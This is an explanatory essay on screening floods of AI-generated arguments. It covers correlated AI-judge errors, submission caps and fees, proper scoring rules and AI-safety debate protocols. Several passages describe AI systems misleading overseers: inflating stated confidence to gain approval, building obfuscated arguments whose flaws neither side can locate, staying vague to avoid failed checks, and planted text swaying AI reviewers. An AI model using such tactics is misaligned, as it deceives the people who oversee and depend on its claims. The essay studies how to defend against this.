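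None of these experiments generated 1,000 versions and kept the best, so we don't know how much doing so would help against a real filter. The bank could measure this by having one model rewrite changes known to be unsound so that they score as highly as possible, then counting how many pass. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to run tests like this before letting an AI score influence any decision. Conferences also have to guard against text that authors plant in a paper to sway AI reviewers.

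### Several judges, the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to have several AI judges vote. If nine judges are each wrong on 20% of items, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on only about 2%. An author would also have to fool five judges instead of one.

AI judges' mistakes aren't independent, though. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is *r*, they provide about as much evidence as

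*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

Other panels have given similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. *SynthAVE* (2026) put the figure at 2.6 for a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product information for online shops. Checking product information is very different from judging a research paper, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

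Choosing models from different developers helps a little. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the family, prompt or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

AI reviewers of scientific papers also agree with one another a good deal. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Hatzel and colleagues point out that human reviewers in the same sample agreed with each other about as little as they agreed with the AI reviewers, with a correlation of 0.14. The AI reviewers might agree because they all see something real that individual humans miss, or because they all reward the same superficial features. We can't tell which from the scores alone, but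 on tasks with an answer key, AI judges do tend to be wrong on the same questions.

A bank that wanted to save money might have a cheap model decide the easy cases and pass the uncertain ones to a better model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this arrangement with Jev, a cheap classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may be matters of taste, because human raters disagreed on most of the items that more than one person rated.

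This is the worst pattern for a two-stage filter, since the cheap model never forwards the cases where it is confidently wrong, and the better model would rarely correct them anyway. Starting with Jev and using the same three language models as the second stage beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight. But on seven of nine question sets, the two stages together matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

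Voting helped even less in *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), where small models marked answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The *SynthAVE* panel did beat each of its members, so adding judges can still be worthwhile when they cost little to run.

If ten models all reject one of the bank's changes, that is stronger evidence than a single rejection, but far less than ten times as strong, because the models can make the same mistakes. To find those shared mistakes, the engineer would have to read some of the changes that all ten rejected.

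## Can making submission costly again reduce the flood?

AI has made arguments easier to produce, but an institution can try to receive fewer of them by making submission harder or more expensive, in addition to filtering those that arrive. How much this helps depends on who stops submitting. A rule that removes sound and unsound arguments in equal proportion saves reading time but leaves the share of sound arguments unchanged.

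### What effort used to reveal

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly action can reveal a quality of the person who takes it, provided the action costs less for people who have that quality. Suppose that getting an argument read is worth $100 to any author. An author who understands the subject can write a convincing case in an hour, which costs $30 in time. An author who doesn't understand it needs five hours, which cost $150. Only the first author will write one, so a reader who receives a convincing case can infer that its author understands the subject before checking any of its claims. If AI can write the case for $1, both authors will send one, and the reader can no longer make that inference.

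In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured this change on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one engaged with the particular job. They used click records to measure how long freelancers took to apply after opening a job post.

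Before ChatGPT, proposals that took workers longer to write got higher scores, even when compared with other proposals by the same worker. On jobs that paid $30 to $250, a proposal that was one standard deviation better helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers would pay more for a worker whose proposal showed signs of thought about the job. Good English and a professional tone made no clear difference.

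By spring 2024, the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, while the median time spent had fallen from 42 seconds to 26. The value of a better proposal had dropped from $26 to about $15, and scores no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time. Employers received an average of 63 applications per job, up from 29.

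To estimate the loss, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Good workers were hired less because they tended to charge more and employers had little besides price to judge by. Reputation and the other details employers could see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Yet the combined gains of workers and employers fell by 1%, and employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

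The 19% comes from a simulation in which proposals carry no information. Real employers still gave them some weight in 2024, so the figure is probably closer to a worst case than to what had happened by then. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also used data from Freelancer, found that cover letters had become less informative but found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed. These results are partly compatible, since an employer can hire the wrong person without hiring fewer people.

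*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that giving applicants AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. It might decrease them if, for example, evaluators used to reject good candidates for clumsy English. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but didn't get applicants more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that influenced recruiters less.

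### Caps on the number of submissions

Most of the new rules for scientific papers limit how many each person can submit. Since October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person at most two new submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five papers in 2027. The US National Institutes of Health has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher since September 2025. The agency had found that one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round.

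Submissions have kept rising so far. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. The organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. In early November, STOC's public list had 1,665, about twice the earlier totals. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew more slowly, by 50% and 66% in their latest editions. STOC might have grown even faster without its limit of five submissions per author, which at least one author reached.

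The first month of arXiv's cap is hard to interpret. Submissions rose by 1,789 from September to October, or about 4%, but October is a day longer, and submissions per day rose by only 1%. STOC's attempt to control its own flood of submissions may also have contributed to the increase. Its *Call for Papers* required authors to submit every paper to arXiv by 2 November, and STOC's 1,665 papers are nearly as many as the whole increase. However, many of those authors would have used arXiv anyway, and some had posted earlier or waited until November.

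Caps do little when most of the growth comes from authors below the limit. Fewer than 0.2% of authors sent more than 20 papers to ICLR 2026, so the 20-paper limit that ICLR set for 2027 affects almost nobody. ICLR also limited each person to one paper that had no author qualified to review. About 20% of the 2026 papers had no qualified author, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted more than one such paper. The rule would therefore have removed less than 8% of that year's submissions. ICLR's organisers expected this share to be much higher for 2027, but submissions nearly tripled despite both limits.

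A cap can reduce the number of submissions, but it raises the proportion that are sound only if authors can tell which of their arguments are sound. Suppose an author has 20 arguments, four of them sound, and can send two. If she can tell which are sound, both of the arguments she sends will be sound. If an AI wrote all 20 and she can't tell them apart, on average only 20% of what she sends will be sound, the same as without the cap.

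Authors can also get round caps by working together. arXiv's limit applies to whoever uploads the paper, so members of large groups can take turns uploading, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that their rule for newcomers gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade "gift authorships" on papers they didn't work on, and say they are watching for this.

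Avasthi's (2026) more basic objection is that arXiv's cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have. A careful researcher who uses AI well might finish three good papers in a month, and arXiv counts rejected submissions towards the limit too. But moderators' time is limited even without a cap, and a few prolific authors then use up much of it. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools, which seems the best defence of it. A permanent cap would be easier to justify if authors with a good record could earn a higher one.

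Capping submissions from each AI system would not help the bank's engineer if a team could start another copy. She would have to cap each team's submissions instead, and the team would need some way to tell which of its changes were best.

### Fees and deposits

A flat fee costs everyone the same, so it doesn't meet Spence's condition directly. It can still discourage bad submissions if they are less likely to succeed. The hypothetical judge in the first section finds 90% of sound arguments convincing and 30% of unsound ones. If convincing her is worth $500, sending a sound argument is worth $450 on average and sending an unsound one is worth $150. A $200 fee therefore deters authors who know their argument is unsound, but not those with a sound one.

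If unsound arguments become persuasive enough to convince the judge 80% of the time, sending one is worth $400, and the same fee deters nobody. Only a fee between $400 and $450 would then deter unsound arguments without also deterring sound ones. How well a fee works therefore depends on how well the judge can tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

A refundable deposit works better because an author with a sound argument usually gets it back. In 2006, Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed deposits as a remedy for unwanted email. A stranger emailing someone would put up a sum set by the recipient, who would read the message and then decide whether to keep the money. The table shows an author's average gain from sending an argument if the author forfeits the deposit whenever the judge is unconvinced.

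| | Sound argument | Unsound, convinces 30% of the time | Unsound, convinces 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No charge | $450 | $150 | $400 |
| $200 fee | $250 | −$50 | $200 |
| $300 deposit | $420 | −$60 | $340 |
| $2,500 deposit | $200 | −$1,600 | −$100 |

A large enough deposit deters unsound arguments even when they are very persuasive, but few authors can risk losing $2,500 when the judge wrongly rejects one sound argument in ten. A reader who keeps forfeited deposits also has a reason to reject arguments, so a journal would do better to give the money to someone else.

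Many economics and finance journals already charge for submission. A $100 fee means little to a well-funded laboratory and a lot to a student in a poor country, so fees partly select for wealth. Waivers help, as does making the first paper free. The 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence charged $100 per paper but exempted papers whose authors had no other submission there. That puts the cost on people who submit a lot, although authors can avoid it by dividing papers among colleagues.

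A bug bounty is the reverse of a submission fee, because a software project pays people who report security flaws. An AI-written report costs almost nothing to send and might earn hundreds of dollars. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data-transfer program, said that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to less than 5% starting in 2025. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. This removed a reason to send careless reports, but also a reason for skilled people to spend days looking for real flaws.

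### Videos, bans and endorsements

STOC also requires a 20-to-30-minute video for each submission, in which a visible author explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. This should be easier for an author who understands the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Papers without a video count as withdrawn, so the list of 1,665 may have shrunk after the video deadline of 16 November.

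Someone who did the work can record a talk like this in an afternoon, while someone who only prompted a model has to learn the subject or read out a script, so the video comes closer to Spence's condition than a fee does. But it tests whether the author understands the argument, and an author can understand an argument thoroughly without noticing that it is wrong. The test makes sense for STOC's organisers, who mainly wanted speakers able to answer questions at the conference.

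Videos also take time to watch. If one member of the 99-person programme committee watched each video, at an average of 25 minutes, the committee would spend almost 700 hours watching, or seven hours per member. STOC doesn't require reviewers to watch, but lets them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That saves time, but reviewers will wrongly reject some good work by bad speakers.

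A ban penalizes only authors who are caught. arXiv suspends authors for a year if a paper contains what its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover comments from the model, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at arXiv's scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

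The high standard of proof protects innocent authors, but it also means the ban mostly catches people who didn't read their own paper. An author can avoid it by having a program check that every reference exists. The ban would remove some of the laziest submissions, but not unsound ones that are well presented.

Endorsement makes an existing author do part of the screening. Gault reports that an academic email address used to be enough for new arXiv authors, but since January 2026 they have needed an endorsement from an established author. The rule strengthens caps and bans by making new identities harder to create. But it also shuts out people who know nobody in the field, and endorsers who risk nothing have little reason to be careful. arXiv could give them a reason by suspending their right to endorse when someone they vouched for is banned.

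ICLR's limit on newcomers raises the same fairness problem. ICLR's organisers said many papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors were excellent, though the acceptance rate for such papers was about half that for papers by programme committee members. The limit still allows these authors one paper, which seems better than excluding them.

### Costs for AI debaters

An AI debater doesn't spend money, and writing another page takes it no noticeable effort. A developer can still penalize it by subtracting from its reward in training when it does something unwanted. Penalizing it after training would change nothing unless the developer used the penalties in further training.

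The simplest way to cap an AI debater's output is to limit the number of claims it can make. If it makes 40 claims, one of them false, and the judge checks two at random, she has a 5% chance of picking the false one. If it makes only five claims and one is still false, her chance rises to 40%. The limit can also hurt honest debaters, because some true conclusions need more than five steps. A debater might also squeeze several claims into one long sentence, so the developer has to define a claim narrowly or limit the number of words as well.

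A penalty for claims that fail a check works better alongside such a limit. Suppose winning a debate earns a reward of 1, and a false claim raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, so it is worth 0.3 to the debater. If the judge has a 5% chance of checking the claim, the penalty has to be more than 6 to make lying unprofitable. If the chance is 40%, a penalty above 0.75 is enough.

Smaller penalties help because checks sometimes fail true claims. If a check wrongly fails 2% of true claims and the judge makes two checks per debate, an honest debater loses 0.24 on average with a penalty of 6, but only 0.03 with a penalty of 0.75. If penalties for honest mistakes are too large, the debater will learn in training to say as little as possible.

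If a developer penalises only failed claims, the debater may also learn to be vague, because claims that nobody can test won't fail. For example, a check could disprove "no payment posts twice if the network drops" but could hardly disprove "this change improves payment handling". The judge could counter this by ignoring any claim that doesn't come with a way to check it.

### Scoring stated confidence

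A developer can also make the system report its confidence and score the answer once the truth is known. The scoring rule matters because some rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a system assigns a 70% probability to a change being safe, and its score is its reported confidence if the change is safe and one minus that confidence if it isn't. Reporting 70% then gives an average score of 0.58, while reporting 100% gives 0.70.

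A proper scoring rule gives a system its best average score when it states the probability it actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is a penalty. If the system states probability *p* that a change is safe, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² when the change is safe and *p*² when it isn't. The table shows the penalties for a system that believes the probability is 70%.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if safe | Penalty if unsafe | Average penalty |
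| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

In general, if the system believes *q* and states *p*, its average penalty is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term depends only on how uncertain the system is. The second is a penalty for misstating its belief, which is zero for an honest answer and grows with the square of the exaggeration.

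The Brier score also restores the condition that Spence described. If a system's own estimate is 95% that a change is safe, reporting 95% brings an average penalty of about 0.05. If its estimate is 50%, reporting 95% brings an average penalty of about 0.45. The average penalty is therefore about nine times as large when the system doesn't have the confidence it reports, although writing the claim is free in both cases.

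But the system usually has other rewards. Suppose the bank approves any change with a stated confidence of 90% or more, and training gives a reward of 0.5 for approval. A system that is 70% confident can say 90% and add only 0.2², or 0.04, to its expected Brier penalty, so exaggerating raises its total reward. To prevent this, the developer would have to multiply the Brier penalty by more than 12.5 or stop rewarding approval.

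The bank also needs to learn how well both approved and rejected changes work. If it never tests rejected changes, a system can avoid the penalty by stating low confidence whenever it is unsure. Testing a random sample of all changes, whatever the stated confidence, would fix this.

Some claims, such as that a long proof is correct or that a system has no hidden aims, have no outcome that anyone will observe soon. If a developer used the judge's verdict as the outcome instead, the system would get its best score by predicting how likely the judge is to be convinced. A very persuasive system could then accurately report 95% for an argument it had identified as unsound.

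## In theory, can a debate show the judge which claim to check?

An overseer who can't soon check an AI system's claim against an outcome can still reward a second system for finding the worst flaw in the argument for that claim. The second system then chooses which point in the argument to attack, and the judge reads only that point.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a zero-sum game. Two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. Nobody tells either system to defend a false answer, and both may give the same answer. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle.

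Papers on debate usually call the system that makes the main claim Alice and its opponent Bob. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two might argue about a software change. Alice submits a large change, and Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. Bob replies that one step uses a library, a package of ready-made code, that doesn't do what Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. If this were one of the bank's 400 changes, the engineer could look up the version in a minute, without reading the rest of the change.

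### Following one path through an argument

A complete case for the change would include every objection to every line and every answer to those objections, which is far too much to read. A debate follows only one path through these objections and answers. If both debaters choose their points well, its outcome is evidence about everything they left out. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can't judge the moves of two professionals but can see who wins.

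For this to work, a debater has to lose if the opponent refutes a single point, even if the debater's other points are good. Judges may find this rule unnatural. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge might keep believing an emotionally convincing point after seeing that another point from the same debater was misleading. A debater who drops one argument and switches to another also has to lose, since otherwise a liar could keep switching to avoid being refuted.

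Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can shrink a large question. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice says there are 78,499. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must also say how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. Her two counts have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which half to check. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, say 561. Alice must claim it is prime, but the judge divides it by 3 and finds that it isn't. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob could not have won.

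Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's reach. A judge working alone can settle questions that she can answer in a reasonable time. If one AI system gives her answers, she can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. With a debate between perfect players, she can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical number of steps. ("Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.)

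They also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued over which digit a picture showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the programs took turns choosing. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In that version, the lying program had to name its false answer before the game began. It did much better when it could change its answer during the game.

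### Cross-examination

Splitting a question in half again and again takes many rounds. In cross-examination, Alice writes out all her work at the start, so Bob needs only one move. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, used this method to calculate how little a judge has to read. It works as follows:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, ending with her answer.
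2. Bob either accepts the computation or names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads which step Bob named, then Alice's result for that step and its two inputs.
4. If the result doesn't follow from the inputs, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

Bob also wins if he points to the last step and its result contradicts the answer Alice promised to prove.

Each step is a simple logical operation on two bits, such as AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If Alice wrote 1 for an AND step with inputs 1 and 0, the judge can see the mistake immediately. If her final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, because correct steps lead to the correct answer. Bob therefore has a mistake to point to whenever her answer is wrong, and none if all her steps are right.

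The number of bits the judge has to read is at most

log₂(size) + 3,

where size is the number of steps. A computation with 2²⁰ steps has 1,048,576 of them. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means, one bit for its result and two for its inputs, or 23 bits in total. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit, so a billion steps would take about 33. If the judge instead checked one step at random, she would have about a one in a million chance of finding a single error.

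Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a problem's debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge can read in a debate that guarantees the right answer. They proved that this number is at least log₂(*n*) if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers that minimum by at most three bits, even if she is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

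Cross-examination guarantees that the judge needs to read very few bits of the input, but the number depends on how many steps the computation takes. For a million-bit input, the guarantee is 43 bits if the computation takes *n*² steps, where *n* is the input's length. The claim that about 20 bits would be enough, however complex the problem, seems too optimistic, because 20 is the minimum for an input of that size.

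The debaters can even argue about the judge's reasoning. Suppose a judge would normally have to read a whole debate and apply a long list of rules to reach a verdict. Alice can write out how the rules apply, step by step, and Bob can point to a step she got wrong. But this requires an exact description of how the judge decides, and nobody has one for a human judge or a usable one for a large language model.

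### What cross-examination takes for granted

Cross-examination moves the work from the judge to the debaters. Alice has to write out a million steps and Bob has to check them. This suits a bank whose AI systems are cheap to run and whose engineer is busy, but it works only if Bob can find the error. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) made a more realistic assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their protocols, an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computing even against an opponent that uses exponentially more, but the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could judge. For a software change, that would mean documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Many sound arguments would be too long to write out.

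The judge also has to be able to settle the step that Bob picks. Reading 23 bits is quick, but a single sentence in an ordinary argument might take an hour to understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the other says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until they disagree about a single inference. The judge may be able to check its logic even if she doesn't know what the terms mean. The critic can't move on to another lemma, because he has already said that this was the *first* mistake.

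Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, with good reason. A debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but isn't, and the judge might not follow the opponent's explanation of the flaw. Some arguments also depend on expert intuitions that nobody knows how to break into simple steps.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a more basic problem they had found in debates between people, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the error.

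Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them would take far more computing power than anyone has. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. If she were wrong, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root. She splits this range into a lower and an upper part and claims that neither contains a factor.

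Bob knows from the quick test that one of those two claims is false, but he doesn't know which, so he can't honestly single one out. To do that, he would have to know roughly where the factor is. If he could answer reliably every time Alice split a range, about a thousand answers would give him the factor itself.

A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose the honest side shows the result of the quick test and proves in two steps that the test is reliable. The opponent can reply that one of those steps must be wrong, without saying which. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is fine and the other says has a flaw somewhere. If she expands the argument and checks one small claim at random, she will almost always find it true, even when the argument is unsound.

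Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest side could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Their stronger evidence is that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

They also gave a recipe for doing so. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the main answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the main answer is wrong. The sub-claim must also sound reasonable and be strong enough to support the main answer. After many repetitions, either the main answer is true or the argument contains many false sub-claims that together make the answer look well supported.

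Honest arguments about the same problems could be just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano showed two that each had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out. The largest disagreement about the smallest claims was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

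They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking it at random would find a flaw if it had one. Random checking works this way for short arguments and for robust ones, which are wrong only if many of their steps are wrong. In other cases, Bob can't tell the judge which step to check, and debate loses its main advantage over random checking.

### Estimating instead of finding

If Bob can't find a flaw, he may still be able to say how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, is built on this idea. They revised it in July 2026, after three researchers who then joined as authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

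1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. Alice chooses one sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that sub-claim, until they reach one that a human judge can settle.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates don't fit his earlier one and she correctly predicted the direction of the mismatch. She loses if she predicted the wrong direction. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces Bob's new estimates. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so catching Bob late makes up for any earlier losses.

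Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob doesn't know which claim is false, so he says only that one of them is, and gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either. Say she bets that Bob's estimate for one claim is too low. She gains 0.01 if the claim is true, which happens 99% of the time, and loses 0.99 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, so she can't profit from a flaw that she can't find herself.

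But Bob can also use the same estimates to defeat an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true, her conclusion needs every one of them, and Bob wrongly insists that one is false. He again gives each a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but whichever sub-claim Alice picks, she can show only that his estimate is off by one percentage point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. An argument that needs all of its 100 sub-claims has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If an argument concludes that a majority of studies support a drug, and two thirds of them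 do, ρ is only 4.

An unstable argument usually loses even if it is true, so the protocol is more likely to reject a true claim than to accept a false one. At the bank, Alice therefore couldn't argue that a change is safe through a long chain of reasoning in which every step must be right. She would need something like a set of overlapping tests, so that the conclusion holds even if a few of the tests are poor.

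The guarantee against false acceptance holds only on average over many questions, so a particular lie might still succeed. Bob's winning strategy also depends on how Alice plays. The upper bound on the computation Bob needs grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim, so Alice can break a claim into only a few parts at a time.

Barnes thinks prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano gave. Replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she wrote that the stability requirement rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. She had always seen the problem as how to accept such honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. But she also said her recipe for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim.

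How much this matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and Irving hope that independent evidence will help, because a conclusion that rests on many separate findings can still hold if a few of them are wrong. But the judge would have to tell whether the findings are separate, since ten studies that use the same faulty data are worth little more than one.

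Irving added in the discussion that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, for instance because both are copies of the same model. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to hide flaws that Bob can't estimate. Training is another obstacle. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on this protocol and didn't get truthful debaters.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

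*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol that works for the same kinds of problem. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on how the sub-claims determine the main claim, for example by majority. Bob can then object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate moves to it.

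Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a certain method, and names 66 that she says do. If her main claim is false, at most 49 papers support the method, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance (slightly more than 1/4) of choosing one she is wrong about.

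Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the method. If she is wrong about just one, she no longer has a majority, and Bob should object because a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding the error.

| Papers that Alice says support the method | Fewest she must be wrong about if her main claim is false | Lowest chance that a random check finds one | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
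| 90 of 99 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |
| 75 of 99 | 26 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, which measures how rarely a saboteur could change each of Alice's statements about the sub-claims and still overturn the conclusion every day. To avoid notice, he varies which statements he changes. If his best plan changes each one on at most one day in ρ, the sensitivity is ρ. With 66 papers, he has to change 17 statements a day. If he rotates through them evenly, he changes each one on 17 days out of 66, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, he needs only one change a day, so he changes each statement on one day in 50 and the sensitivity is 50.

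Bob can use the same calculation to choose what to check. He gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Subject to that, he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible, and this minimum equals ρ. He then picks one sub-claim at random, where each sub-claim's probability is its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, Alice's false statements must include enough errors to overturn it, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.

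The weights are equal for a simple majority but can differ for other arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on a safety audit as well as on the 66 papers, and that overturning it would take either one false statement about the audit or 17 about the papers. Bob should then check the audit about 20% of the time and each paper about 1.2% of the time. This gives him at least a 20% chance of finding an error if Alice has made enough false statements of either kind to overturn her conclusion. An overseer could use the same reasoning to decide which parts of an argument to read, even without a debate.

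### Three levels of sub-claims

A judge may not be able to tell whether a paper supports the method, so Alice might have to break that down too. Suppose her claim about each paper rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 smaller claims, and each of those rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 smaller ones still. At every level, if the claim under discussion is false, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false one below it. The chance that the judge ends up checking a false claim is therefore at least

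1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

One run would usually miss the lie, but the overseer can repeat the debate. About 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. The judge settles one small claim at the end of each run, so she settles about 190 of the 970,299 (99³) claims at the lowest level. An honest Alice passes every check if she knows the truth about her sub-claims and can find an argument that isn't too sensitive.

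Without Bob's right to object, Alice could claim a majority of only 50 out of 99 at each level. The chance of catching her in one run could then be as low as 1 in 125,000, and the overseer would need about 370,000 runs.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask for rulings but can't look inside the judge's mind to see how she reaches them. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of *d* levels, then being right with probability at least 1 − ε requires at least

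(1 − 2ε)ρ^*d*

rulings. For three levels with a sensitivity of 4 and a 5% error rate, that is 58. The proof uses something like the saboteur again. Whichever claims the judge and Bob plan to check, with fewer rulings than this there is always a way to place errors that overturns the conclusion and that they will probably miss.

The minimum of 58 counts every ruling that Bob or the judge obtains, including any that Bob gets from an AI model imitating the judge, so a person doesn't have to make them all. The 2023 protocol could reduce the judge's own share to a single ruling, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree of nearly a million claims.

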